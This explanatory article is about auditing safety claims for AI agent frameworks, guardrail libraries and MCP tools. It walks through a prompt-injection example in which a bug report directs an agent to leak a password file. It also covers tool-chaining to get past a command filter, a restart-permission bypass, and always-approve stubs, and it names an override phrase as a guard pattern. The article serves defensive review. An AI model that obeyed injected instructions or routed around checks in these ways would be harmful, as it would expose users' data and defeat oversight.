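Tags can change. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026) compared archived copies of public repositories and found 10,171,046 tag alterations in 188,713 of them. The affected repositories were only 0.41% of those with at least one tag and two archived copies, and half of them had three alterations or fewer. A deleted tag produces an error when someone tries to use it, but if a maintainer moves `v1.4.0` to a newer commit, the tag still works and the reviewer may conclude that the old package includes features added later. Git normally won't overwrite a tag that the reviewer already has, so an error from `fetch --tags` can be the first sign that someone has moved one.

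Developers can also rewrite the commits. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) found rewritten histories in 1.22 million of 111 million public repositories, or about 1.1%. After a rewrite, a commit that a reviewer noted in January may no longer be on the branch in June, and its replacement may have a different date. Rewrites are uncommon enough that a reviewer needn't suspect one every time, but they are one reason to keep a copy of the repository as well as a note of the commit.

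A reviewer who searches the right package will catch all of these errors. For a suspected backport, that means unpacking both 1.3.6 and the newest release.

### Microsoft's information-flow control

Whether a release includes a security feature can depend on the language and version, as with FIDES, Agent Framework's defence against prompt injection. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and by how confidential it is. When an agent combines content, the result gets the most restrictive of the labels. Before the agent uses a tool, FIDES compares the labels with the limits set for that tool and can block the call.

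Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker submits a report containing hidden instructions to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. If the model obeys and reads the file, FIDES treats the conversation as private. The comment tool accepts only public content, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. This works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, as long as the developer has labelled the data and set the tool's limits correctly.

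Microsoft's (2026) release notes for Python version 1.3.0, published on 7 May, list FIDES as an addition to the core package. Microsoft's *agent-framework-core 1.26.0* (2026), which lists every version of that package, dates 1.3.0 to 8 May. The announcement on 20 May described FIDES as experimental, opt-in, and available from 1.3.0 onwards.

That announcement gives instructions only for Python and doesn't warn .NET developers that they can't use the feature. But as of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation described FIDES as available only in Python, with a .NET version "coming soon", and advised .NET developers to require human approval for high-risk tools in the meantime.

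Releasebot's notes for .NET versions 1.24.0 to 1.28.0, published between 7 October and 9 November, still do not mention FIDES. Microsoft continued to develop the feature for Python, adding another experimental option in Python version 1.26.0 on 12 November. Release notes can be incomplete, so searching the .NET packages would give a firmer answer. On the evidence available, a comparison that gave "Microsoft Agent Framework" a single tick for this defence would be wrong for .NET users.

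The announcement and the documentation also differ on what happens if a developer forgets to label a tool. According to the announcement, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted. According to the documentation, it treats the output as untrusted, which is much safer. Microsoft may have changed the default after 1.3.0, or one of the pages may be wrong. Someone still using 1.3.0 would have to check that package's code to find out which default applies.

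A reviewer could normally look up the default's history in the Agent Framework repository, but on 25 November Microsoft (2026) announced that the repository was temporarily unavailable as a precaution and gave no date for its return. Eight days earlier, someone had uploaded two unauthorised versions of the Python package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI. Both contained code that stole credentials, and PyPI no longer has either version.

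If the repository is unavailable, a reviewer with an old copy can still run the Git commands on it. Anyone else can find the first Python release with FIDES by downloading `agent-framework-core` 1.2.2 and 1.3.0 and checking which contains the `agent_framework.security` module. This takes a little longer if the release notes don't indicate which versions to check.

### Comparing features at each stage

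Suppose Mailhand 1.4.0 came out on 2 March, the developers merged the approval prompt on 11 March, and a reviewer checks the project on 20 March. The project's documentation describes five safety features. Four are in the code at the repository head, three are in the latest release, and two are in the default install.

| Feature | Documentation | Repository head | Release 1.4.0 | Default install | What a comparison may say |
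|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly sending limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Included in 1.4.0 |
| Blocked-recipient list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Included in 1.4.0 |
| Attachment scanner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Available in 1.4.0 as an optional extra |
| Approval prompt | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not in 1.4.0; merged on 11 March and unreleased on 20 March |
| Impersonation warning | Yes | No | No | No | Documented, but not found in the code on 20 March |
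| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **3** | **2** | |

"Included" means only that an ordinary installation contains the feature. The claim that Mailhand "limits sending to 50 emails an hour" belongs in the comparison only if someone has tested the limit.

The attachment scanner is the easiest feature to treat unfairly. Leaving it out would deny the developers credit for something any user can add with one command, but listing it alongside the sending limit would suggest that everyone who installs Mailhand has it. The comparison can list the scanner with the command that adds it. Stating what Mailhand does with attachments when the scanner isn't installed would also help, because an agent that refuses to open them is much safer than one that opens them unscanned.

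The comparison needs both dates for the approval prompt, because its statement about the prompt will be out of date when 1.5.0 is released. The impersonation warning needs more caution, because the developers may not have written it yet, may have removed it, or may have included it under a name the reviewer didn't search for. Asking the maintainers before publication could prevent a correction later.

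Suppose the reviewer also examines a rival email agent with three features in its default install. A fair comparison would count two features for Mailhand and three for the rival, or use another column for both products. A sales page might well compare Mailhand's five documented features with the rival's three installed ones, which would make Mailhand look better than it is.

### Giving credit for unreleased work

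Maintainers may object that counting only released features penalises fast-moving projects. If Mailhand's developers add a safety feature every week, a comparison based on the last release leaves out their most recent work, while a rival that hasn't changed in a year loses nothing. The comparison may also be out of date by the time people read it. Microsoft published 26 versions of the core Agent Framework package between 8 May and 12 November 2026, about one a week. A review that took a month to write would probably be about four versions behind when it was published.

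The reviewer can meet much of this objection by listing unreleased work separately, with the date the developers merged it. Readers can then see that Mailhand is about to get an approval prompt without thinking they already have one. The reviewer can also check for a new release just before publishing and repeat the comparison later.

There are good reasons not to add the unreleased features to the main total. Developers might revert a feature before releasing it, as Microsoft's developers did with the progress reports. A planned feature can also take much longer than expected. For example, the .NET version of FIDES was still missing from the release notes about five months after the documentation described it as coming soon.

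The objection is also weaker for projects that release often, because a project that publishes a version every week leaves most of its finished features unreleased for only a few days. A release-only comparison is harder on projects that merge work quickly but rarely publish it, but users of those projects do have to wait for the protection.

Maintainers can make these comparisons easier by stating the first version that contains each feature. Anthropic's *Week 25 · June 15–19, 2026* (2026) summarizes changes to Claude Code, including more precise permission rules, and its heading gives the range of versions covered, so readers with an older version can tell that they need to update. By contrast, in June 2026 Microsoft's *Changelog* for its Agent Governance Toolkit, a collection of safety tools for AI agents, contained only the words "Documentation coming soon," although the toolkit's website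 listed packages for several programming languages and tutorials on features such as prompt injection detection and a kill switch.

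## Counting safety features

Makers often sum up a product's protection with an inventory count, such as "30 guards" or "470 tests". Anyone can download the release and count, but two careful people can get different totals if they disagree about what makes something one feature. For example, "30 guards" could mean thirty separate protections or five protections listed under thirty names. A counting rule, set before the count begins, states what the reviewer is counting, when two entries count as one, and what an entry must do to count at all.

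### How a count grows

Developers who rename a function often keep the old name working so they don't break users' programs. A list of names then has two entries, or aliases, for the same code. A preset that turns on several existing guards also adds an entry without adding a protection.

Variants of one pattern are harder to judge. AgentShield's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which describes a set of security rules for AI agents, lists four rules against goal hijacking, an attack that changes what an agent is trying to do. The rules look for direct injection, encoded injection, role override and delimiter injection. These could count as four features because there are four rules, or as one because they all address the same threat. Either count is defensible, but a comparison has to use the same method for AgentShield and its rival.

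A count may also include stubs. The Rust package agent_guard names four Linux security mechanisms that could contain an AI agent: BPF LSM, cgroup v2, Landlock and seccomp. According to *agent-guard* on Docs.rs, the Rust documentation site, version 0.1.0 doesn't enforce any of them yet. The function that should set up the sandbox only changes an internal true-or-false value, and the roadmap lists all four mechanisms as future work. Docs.rs' *Crate agent_guard* repeats this notice above the package's reference documentation and warns developers not to rely on the package to contain agents in production. A reviewer who only searched the code for names such as `seccomp` would wrongly count four working mechanisms instead of zero.

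Most stubs aren't labeled as stubs. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* compares Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit with a list of risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. Its lessons learned include two incidents that Microsoft traced to stubs in trust verification code. The stubs always returned `True`, so they approved whatever they were supposed to check. Microsoft has since added a rule to its automatic code reviewer that flags such stubs as critical.

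Some guardrails exist but need a separate service, which may cost money. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* includes guardrails that use other companies' managed services alongside ones that run on NVIDIA's own or open models. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists connections to several security vendors, including DynamoAI, EnkryptAI and Gray Swan. These connections can be useful to someone who already has an account with the vendor, but they don't protect anyone who installs the package without one.

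Test counts can also be confusing, because a "test" may be something the product does for users or a check on the product's own code. Agent Security Harness, a Python package, attacks a user's AI agent or server and reports which attacks succeed, so its 470 tests are the product itself. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) reports more than 9,500 tests at launch, but these check the toolkit's own code. Read the Docs' *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, gives a later figure of more than 13,000. A large number of such tests is a good sign of care, but it doesn't show how many safety features users get, since developers can write a thousand tests for one approval prompt.

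Other makers count risks instead of features. A risk category such as "supply chain vulnerabilities" is broad, and a single measure might address only a small part of it. If one partial measure is enough to call a risk covered, a maker can fairly easily complete a list of ten. AgentShield claims comprehensive coverage of OWASP's list and adds that every built-in rule maps to at least one risk, but this could be true even if the rules for each risk were inadequate.

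### One list, several totals

Suppose Mailhand's developers also publish a library of guards for other email agents and advertise "30 built-in guards" in its README. A reviewer unpacks the release and finds all 30 names. Four are aliases for other guards on the list, three are stubs that approve every email, and two send the email to a paid scanning service. Of the remaining 21, six look for the phrase "ignore your instructions", each in a different language.

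| Step | Change | Guards left |
|---|---|---|
| Count the names in the README | | 30 |
| Remove aliases | −4 | 26 |
| Remove stubs | −3 | 23 |
| Remove guards that need an outside service | −2 | 21 |
| Treat six variants of one pattern as a single guard | −5 | 16 |

The inflation ratio compares the maker's number with the reviewer's:

inflation ratio = claimed count ÷ verified count

For this library, the ratio of claimed to verified guards is 30 ÷ 21, or about 1.43, if the six variants count separately, and 30 ÷ 16, or about 1.88, if they count as one. A ratio of 1 means that the two counts agree, and a ratio below 1 means that the maker claimed too few. "Verified" means only that the release contains a guard that meets the rule. Such a guard can contain real code and still miss most attacks.

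The developers could fairly object to the lower total, because a guard for Korean text protects people whom the English one doesn't, and someone had to write and maintain both. A buyer who wants to know how many kinds of attack the library addresses would still prefer 16. The report could also reasonably count the two guards that use a paid service, provided that the README mentions the subscription. The total would then be 23 guards (a ratio of 1.30), or 18 with the variants merged (a ratio of 1.67).

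A reviewer who chose the rule after seeing these totals could make the library look nearly honest or make almost half of it look like padding. The reviewer should therefore write the rule down before counting and apply it to every product in the comparison. For the total of 21, it might read:

A guard counts if an ordinary installation of the named version contains code that can block, change or hold an email without using an outside service. Code that goes by several names counts once. Guards that look for different text count separately.

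The reviewer also has to put each name in only one group. If one of the four aliases pointed to a stub, subtracting it as both an alias and a stub would make the total too low. The ratio is undefined when the verified count is zero, so it is better to write "0 of 4" for agent_guard.

### A self-audit that found errors in both directions

In April 2026 the developers of Agent Security Harness audited their claims about it and the claims made for constitutional-agent, a package that checks an AI agent's decisions against a set of rules. An automated code reviewer had just found nine genuine faults in the harness's code, including a measure that contradicted the definition the developers had cited for it, and they wondered whether the documentation was wrong too. They had to correct 14 files across the two projects.

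The README for devops-actions' *Agent Security Harness* (2026) had a badge showing 466 tests, while older text gave 439. According to the release notes for version 4.4.0, the developers changed these figures to 470 and raised the number of tests for the Model Context Protocol from 14 to 18. The difference was much larger for constitutional-agent. The README listed 77 tests, but the developers found 150 when they ran them.

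All of those claims were too low, and the inflation ratio for constitutional-agent was about 0.51. Developers who add tests without updating the README will understate their work.

Other claims were too high. The documentation for constitutional-agent described a constraint (a rule that an agent must never break) that did not exist in the code. This error matters more than the 73 uncounted tests, because someone might have relied on the missing rule. The harness's documentation also overstated its coverage of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. PyPI's *Agent Security Harness* page for version 4.1.0 claimed that the tests mapped to all 24 requirements, but the project's own detailed comparison marked one as only partly met. The corrected claim was 19 of 20 testable requirements. Because the total also fell from 24 to 20, a reader comparing the two versions would need to know why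 four requirements no longer counted.

A hurried reader can also easily credit a package with numbers that describe a different product. The PyPI page for *constitutional-agent* version 0.1.0 lists 12 hard constraints. Further down, it mentions 17 constraints and 1,808 tests, but these belong to the larger internal system from which the developers extracted the package.

After the audit, the developers added an automatic check that runs whenever someone pushes a change to the repository. A script counts the tests in the source code and compares the total with the numbers in the project's configuration file and README badge. If the numbers differ, the build fails. This fix is sensible and takes little effort, and other projects could use it to check their counts of guards or rules.

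The check can't correct copies of the number elsewhere. AgentIndex's directory entry for the harness, *red-team-blue-team-agent-fabric*, marked as updated on 26 May 2026, still listed 466 tests in its short description and 470 in the text below.

An automatic check also can't decide what counts as a test. The release feed from PyPI (2026) lists 189 tests for the harness on 22 March, 372 on 25 March and 330 on 28 March, with no reason given for the drop of 42. The developers may have deleted tests or changed how they counted them. An automatic check would have kept the badge up to date, but readers would still have needed a note about the drop.

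Even the corrected total is hard to compare with those of other tools. On PyPI, the page for *Agent Security Harness* version 4.4.0 compares it with four rivals, but the row that lists its "470 active tests" gives only descriptions for the others, such as "YARA rules" and "Config checks". The 470 also include 50 tests on jailbreaks and over-refusal, 25 of which check whether an agent wrongly refuses harmless requests. That is worth testing, but a count that included only attacks would leave those 25 out.

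### Thirty guards, 38 or 350

Pkg Stats, which displays information from the npm registry, gives two counts of built-in guards on its page for the npm package *open-guardrail-guards*. The one-line description of version 1.6.2 gives 38, but the README below it gives 30 and lists 30 names.

The description also mentions API key detection and encoding attacks, and neither is among the 30 names. The developers may have added guards and updated the description but not the README, in which case 38 could be correct. Both numbers are the maintainers' own text, however, and only the package file can settle the matter. With version 1.6.2 in the folder `unpacked`, as before, this command prints the lines that make names available to other programs:

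```
find unpacked -name '*.d.ts' -exec grep -Hn 'export' {} +
```

The search covers type declaration files, which many npm packages include. Some of the names it finds will be helpers rather than guards, so the reviewer has to sort them by hand and then check the code behind each guard for aliases and stubs.

The README alone shows that the total depends on the counting rule. Four of its 30 guards pass the decision to an outside language model: `llmJudge`, `hallucination`, `relevance` and `groundedness`. Two more, `ismsP` and `pipa`, are presets for Korean compliance rules. Leaving out all six gives 24. A strict reviewer might also remove `wordCount`, which limits the length of a text and often has little to do with safety. These totals are provisional until someone checks the code.

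The same project's all-in-one package has a much larger discrepancy. According to Pkg Stats' *open-guardrail*, the description of version 2.5.0 advertises 350 guards, while the README lists 30. The inflation ratio is nearly 12 if the README is right, but the description may be right and the README may omit more than 90% of the guards. The description also advertises "zero API calls", although the README lists the four guards that depend on a language model.

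### Packages and risks in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft launched the Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026 with seven packages. Microsoft's *Packages* later gave the number as 14, but its tables list 13: nine core packages and four for particular languages and tools. One of the nine has no installation command because it comes inside another part of the toolkit. A diagram on the page also includes TypeScript, Rust and Go, which aren't in the tables. A reader could count 12, 13 or more packages, depending on which of these they include. Microsoft's changelog is empty, so it has no record of how the number went from seven to 14.

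A user who runs the main installation command may get fewer safety features than claimed. Microsoft's *Agent Governance* describes that command as one install for the complete governance stack and names four components. Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE* has the heading "One Install, Nine Protections" above a table of four packages that together address ten risks.

Those ten risks are from OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. Microsoft's launch post called the toolkit the first to address all ten, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* repeated that it maps to every category. The compliance page marks all ten "Covered". But Microsoft's gap analysis, which also reported the two incidents with stubs, lists 11 risks and rates the toolkit's coverage as full for eight and partial for three. Excluding the eleventh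 risk, coverage is full for seven of the original ten.

The two pages differ most on these three risks:

| Risk | Reason for "Covered" | Gap on the page that marks it "Partial" |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A standard for recording an AI system's models, data and software | Does not generate a list of software components or scan them for vulnerabilities |
| Memory poisoning | Access controls on agent memory and checks by several models | Has no sandbox or integrity checks for memory |
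| Misplaced human trust | Approval workflows for risky actions | Has no built-in approval workflow |

For the supply chain risk, the compliance page cites a component that is a specification document, not a program. The pages contradict each other on human approval. The compliance page names the file that should contain the approval workflow, so a reviewer could look for it in the release. The file's path puts it in an extension, and the core packages may have no equivalent.

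Microsoft's *Compliance* calls the gap analysis its canonical page on OWASP's agentic risks. Using the analysis's seven fully covered risks as the lower number gives a ratio of 10 ÷ 7, or about 1.43. Mailhand's library has the same ratio by coincidence. The seven are Microsoft's own assessment, so nobody has verified them in the sense above. Microsoft labels its mappings as self-assessments and asks readers to report any control that doesn't match its description.

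The choice of counting rule matters more when products are compared. Microsoft's *Competitive Comparison* gives the toolkit 10 out of 10, NeMo Guardrails about 2, Guardrails AI and the AI gateway Portkey about 1 each, and LiteLLM about 0. According to one footnote, a risk counts only if a product addresses its root cause, and partial coverage doesn't count. According to another, the toolkit's 10 out of 10 means that it has components for each risk. The toolkit would not get 10 by the stricter rule or by Microsoft's own gap analysis.

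The rivals' scores don't follow the stricter rule consistently either. In the page's detailed table, LiteLLM has partial marks for three risks and Portkey for two, yet Portkey gets the higher score. Microsoft calls these scores approximate and bases them on the products' documentation. The list of risks also differs, leaving out supply chain vulnerabilities, one of the toolkit's three partial results, and including insecure output handling, which is not on Microsoft's other two lists.

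A full-coverage rating can also leave part of a risk unaddressed. The gap analysis rates the toolkit as fully covering goal hijacking because the toolkit checks incoming messages for blocked patterns. For the same risk, the launch post lists a classifier that judges an agent's intent. Socket, a software security company, considers this classifier the hardest component to evaluate. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. The toolkit might still block the resulting harmful action, but only if the developer's policy forbids it.

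### What to report beside the count

Even a correct count of safety features doesn't show which product is safer, because features differ in what they prevent. One sandbox that keeps an agent away from private files may prevent more harm than twenty filters that search its messages for suspicious phrases. The filters may also overlap, all stopping the same simple attack and missing a slightly unusual one.

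Settings matter as much as the number of features. Microsoft warns on its limitations page that the toolkit allows every action if a developer forgets to load any policies, even though the dashboard may show the agent as "governed". That developer has installed as many features as someone who set up the toolkit properly. In another of Microsoft's examples, a policy allows an agent to read a database and send Slack messages. The agent can then post the customer list in a public channel, because the toolkit checks each action separately and both are allowed.

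Counts are more useful for tracking one product over time. If Mailhand's library falls from 21 guards to 18 under the same counting rule, a user has good reason to find out which three are gone. For comparing products, a table of threats is usually more informative than a total because it shows whether each product does anything about the attacks the buyer is worried about.

A reviewer who does publish a total should give the counting rule, the exact version and the full list of names, with a reason for each one left out. Readers also need to know how many features are on by default, which ones need an outside service, what the product leaves unprotected, and how well the features performed if anyone has tested them. For Mailhand's library, the entry might read:

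Version 2.1.0 lists 30 guards. We left out four aliases, three stubs and two guards that need a paid service, which leaves 21. Six of these look for the same phrase in different languages. Nine of the 21 are on by default, and none checks attachments. We have not tested how many attacks they stop.

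## Comparing a description with the code behind it

Once a reviewer has the right source code, the next job is to find out whether it does what the description claims. The order tool from the study by Shi and colleagues is a good example because the claim is a single sentence and the code is very short. According to the tool's description, a confirmation prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution", but the function behind it, which the study prints in abridged form, submits the order directly:

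```
async def submit_order():
    await exchange.submit_order()
```

### Tracing a claim through the code

The reviewer first splits the sentence into an action and a condition. Here the action is submitting an order, and the condition is that a person has approved it. The claim is true only if the program can never submit an order that a person has not approved.

The next step is to find the entry point, the function that runs when a model calls the tool. Developers register each tool with the MCP server (the program that offers tools to the model), and the registration connects the tool's public name to a function. In Python, the registration is often a `@mcp.tool()` line directly above the function, but it can also be a separate call such as `mcp.add_tool(...)` in another file. Starting from the registration is safer than searching for a function with a likely name, because a project may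 still contain an old `submit_order` function that no tool uses.

From the entry point, the reviewer follows each call into the project's other functions until reaching the action. The order tool needs only one step. A repaired version might look like this:

```
async def submit_order(order):
    if not await user_approves(order):
        return "Order cancelled"
    return await exchange.submit_order(order)
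```

The reviewer then has to read `user_approves` itself. It should ask a person and return `False` if that person declines, doesn't answer or never sees the prompt because of an error. A stub that always returned `True` would look fine to a reviewer who read only the code that calls it. A subtler fault would be if `user_approves` read a `confirmed` field in the order, because the model fills in the order and could set that field itself.

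A working check is not enough if there is another way to the same action. Suppose the developers later add a tool for submitting several orders at once:

```
async def submit_batch(orders):
    for order in orders:
        await exchange.submit_order(order)
```

Single orders now need approval, but batches don't. A reviewer who only read forward from `submit_order` would miss this, so it also helps to search the project for `exchange.submit_order` and trace each direct call back to its entry points.

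OpenClaw had a gap like this in early 2026, according to centminmod's *Explain OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot/Clawdbot)*, a community guide to the agent. A setting called `commands.restart` controls whether the agent may restart the gateway, OpenClaw's main background process. The tool for managing the gateway checked this setting, but the tool for running shell commands didn't. An agent with permission to run OpenClaw's own commands could therefore restart the gateway even when the setting didn't allow it.

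Sometimes an attacker can get around a check by combining two tools that never call each other. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses any containing `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can write a script containing `rm` with the first tool and run it with the second. A reviewer who only follows calls between functions won't find this problem, so it also helps to consider what each tool can leave behind for another to use.

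Zha and colleagues built a program to look for flaws in single tools as well as such combinations. It reported 27,123 possible flaws across 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of them involved more than one tool. Analysts tried to reproduce 150 of the reports in an isolated environment and succeeded with 124, including 19 of the 20 combinations they tried. When they ran only the last tool in each of those 19 combinations, the harmful effect never appeared.

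Before calling the order tool's description false, a reviewer should also consider which program was supposed to request confirmation. A model reaches an MCP server through a host, such as a desktop chat application. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), hosts prompt the user to confirm each tool call by default, so many users of the order tool may see a prompt even though the server doesn't produce one. But hosts can also have an auto-run mode that skips the prompt, and the order would then go through without anyone's approval. A careful reviewer would report that the server itself doesn't request confirmation, and would describe the host's prompt separately.

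Missing approvals are likely to matter more as tools that directly change something in the outside world account for more of tool usage. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 public tools in which the share of usage from such tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Why a keyword search isn't enough

The quickest check is to search the code for a word such as "approval", but the result can be misleading. Python MCP servers can take a tool's description from its docstring, the explanatory text inside the function. If the order tool works this way, a search for "approval" will find only the claim itself. A match could also be a comment, a test or a function that nothing calls. If the search finds nothing, the check may still exist, because the developers may have named it `gate` or used one from a library.

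Security scanners that look for risky patterns can also miss mismatches between a tool's description and its code. Shi and colleagues ran two of them, Semgrep and Bandit, on 197 real tools with such mismatches. Semgrep flagged 5 and Bandit 34. Two scanners made for AI agents and MCP servers flagged 50 and 21. None of the four was designed to compare code with its description. A line that submits an order to an exchange, for example, is ordinary code, and is a problem only when it conflicts with the tool's description.

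Some mismatches contain no telltale word. *Dude* (2026) presents a detector of mismatches between scientific papers and their code. Most of the cases the detector still misses require working out what the code does. In one, the only clue was the range of numbers a function could produce.

### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues published their study in June 2026. They call a mismatch between a tool's description and its code a description-code inconsistency, or DCI. They represent a tool T as a pair (D, C), where D is what the model can see (the tool's name, inputs and description) and C is the code. Their definition is:

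DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ is what the tool does, and Ψ is its effects on its surroundings, such as changes to files. "Claim" refers to the description and "act" to the code. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not contained in". In words, a tool is inconsistent if its function differs from the one described, or if running it has effects that the description omits.

The function given in a description has to match the code exactly, but the description is allowed to list effects that never happen. For instance, it could warn that a tool may overwrite files even if the tool never does.

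The study divides inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrates them with an imaginary tool. The tool's description is "Search local files by name" unless the table gives a different one.

| Subtype | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | The code does more than the description claims | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | The code does less than the description claims | Described as searching local and cloud files, but searches only local ones |
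| Misclaimed functionality | The code does a different task | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description is too vague to set expectations | Described only as "Process local files" |
| Resource overconsumption | The tool uses a lot of computing resources without disclosing it | Indexes the whole disk before searching |
| State mutation | The tool makes a lasting change without disclosing it | Gives everyone full access to the folder |
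| Data leakage | The tool sends data elsewhere without disclosing it | Uploads the search query |

The subtypes overlap. A tool that secretly searches cloud storage probably also sends the search query there, which would be data leakage. The study counts each tool once, under its main subtype.

A missing safeguard usually counts as overclaimed functionality, which is one of the labels Shi and colleagues give the order tool. They also label it a state mutation. That label is harder to justify, because the description is wrong about the approval but openly says that the tool submits orders.

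### Asking a model both ways

The study's detector, DCIChecker, automates much of the tracing described above without running the tools. It finds each tool's registration and description, then collects its entry function and the project's own functions that function calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists calls that may have side effects, such as contacting a website or running another program.

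The limit of three levels is a compromise, because too much code would overwhelm the model that reads it. Among 9,975 tools, about 85% had no calls to project code beyond the second level. The other 15% reached the limit, where 4.7% of the calls led to more of the project's own code. If a tool's approval check were in that remaining code, the detector could wrongly report that the tool had none.

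DCIChecker then gives the description and the collected code to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, in two prompts. The model has to judge whether the description and code are consistent in the direct prompt, and whether they are inconsistent in the reverse prompt. Both times it must explain its answer and, if it finds a problem, name the subtype. The two questions are logically the same, but language models tend to favor the answer that a question's wording suggests.

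If both answers have the same label, the detector accepts that label. If they differ, even just on the subtype, the detector uses a third prompt to have the model arbitrate. The prompt instructs the model to review the description and code independently before considering the two explanations, and to decide whether the alleged problem is a significant violation or a "trivial nitpick".

Shi and colleagues tested the method on 400 real tools, 197 of which people had judged inconsistent. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the method flagged.

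| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse prompt only | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both prompts with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The direct prompt alone found 93 of the 197 inconsistent tools. The reverse prompt alone found all 197 but wrongly flagged 53 consistent ones. The full method needed arbitration for 153 of the 400 tools, so the model's answer depended on the question for more than a third of them. Someone who pastes a README and some code into a chatbot and asks "Does this match?" is using something close to the direct prompt, so a yes may be weak evidence that they match. Asking the opposite question in a separate conversation takes little effort and could catch many more inconsistencies.

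### What the study found

The study's 19,200 tools came from 2,214 servers. Of the tools, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to check. The detector flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those with usable descriptions. It flagged at least one tool on 775 servers (35%).

Overclaiming, the largest subtype at 35.4%, includes much more than missing safeguards, and the study didn't count safety claims separately. Several of its published examples involve safety or privacy, however. According to its description, one database tool ran queries "safely", but its code ran any command it received without validation. Another tool's description implied that it converted PDF files on the user's own computer, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

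The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools, about 8% of all servers, accounted for 60% of flagged tools. On servers with several flagged tools, about two-thirds of those tools belonged to the server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on the same server often share templates and writing habits. A reviewer who finds one overclaimed safeguard therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools.

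### How far the results reach

The study's servers came from an earlier dataset that Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* and built by collecting listings from six online marketplaces between July and September 2025. Shi and colleagues analysed code from public repositories but don't identify the commits or releases, so a reader can't tell which version of the order tool lacked the approval prompt, or whether a later version has one. The package that users installed may also have differed from the repository, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) warns that servers in production may differ substantially from their registry entries.

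The study covers only servers written in Python, which made up nearly 40% of the working servers in the marketplaces. It is also small compared with more recent collections. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gathered 124,267 projects with accessible code from 17 marketplaces.

The 97% recall needs more careful interpretation because of how the test sample was built. Shi and colleagues picked 200 tools that the detector had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two of the researchers judged each tool independently, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 missed inconsistencies among the passed ones. If the judges could see the detector's verdicts, they may also have been inclined to agree with them.

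Half of the sample consisted of flagged tools, but the detector flagged only about one in nine of the tools it checked. Misses are therefore much more common in the full dataset than in the sample. The detector passed 15,123 tools (17,030 − 1,907). If 5 in every 200 of those were really inconsistent, it missed about 378. If 96% of its 1,907 flags were correct, it found about 1,831. That gives:

recall ≈ 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

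This recall estimate is rough because it rests on only five misses. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would put recall between about 68% and 94%. The estimate also implies that about 13% of the tools with descriptions were inconsistent, slightly more than the 11.20% that the detector flagged. The misses don't affect the 96% precision, which depends only on the flagged tools.

Much of the count also depends on the model's judgement. People checked 200 of the 1,907 flagged tools for the accuracy test, but only the detector judged most of the others. Some categories are vague too. The prompts don't set a limit for "excessive" resource use, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a description is too ambiguous. In a separate test with artificial examples, the detector found all 40 overclaimed tools but only 26 of the 40 ambiguous ones. Specific safety claims such as "asks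 for approval first" are much easier to judge than vague descriptions such as "processes data".

How a mismatch is defined also makes a large difference. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, had already compared descriptions with code on 10,240 MCP servers and found substantial mismatches on about 13%. They looked for hidden behaviour, such as a trading server whose documentation didn't mention that it could submit and cancel orders. They treated a difference as ignorable if the description listed a feature that the code lacked, so the order tool's missing approval prompt wouldn't count.

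Shi and colleagues rebuilt this earlier detector from its published description and tried it on their 40 artificial overclaims, of which it found 11. Anyone who uses an automated checker to look for missing safeguards should first make sure it checks for missing features.

### AI models as reviewers of claims

Some AI reviewers check claims against the source code, while others repeat them. The OpenClaw guide began as a synthesis of documentation from five AI models, and centminmod compared how the models had handled two outside security reports. One was an automated scan with 512 findings, eight of them marked critical, and the other was a blog article alleging eight critical flaws. The guide checked the claims against the code and concluded that none of the 16 was a real vulnerability as described.

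| Model | Automated scan | Blog article |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Matched the code on all eight claims | Matched the code on all eight claims |
| Copilot GPT-5.2 | Accurate | Accurate apart from one minor error |
| GLM 4.7 | Mostly accurate | Assessed claims that weren't in the article |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Accepted a false claim | Accepted three claims without checking |
| Kimi K2.5 | Accepted all eight claims | Accepted all eight claims |

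Gemini accepted the scan's claim that two processes could interfere with each other while renewing a login token. The code locks the token's file until the renewal is complete, so reading the relevant source file would have shown that the claim was false. Other claims were harder to assess because they were true but described harmless behavior. For example, OpenClaw stores login tokens as plain text, but it restricts the file to the user's own account, and other command-line tools do the same.

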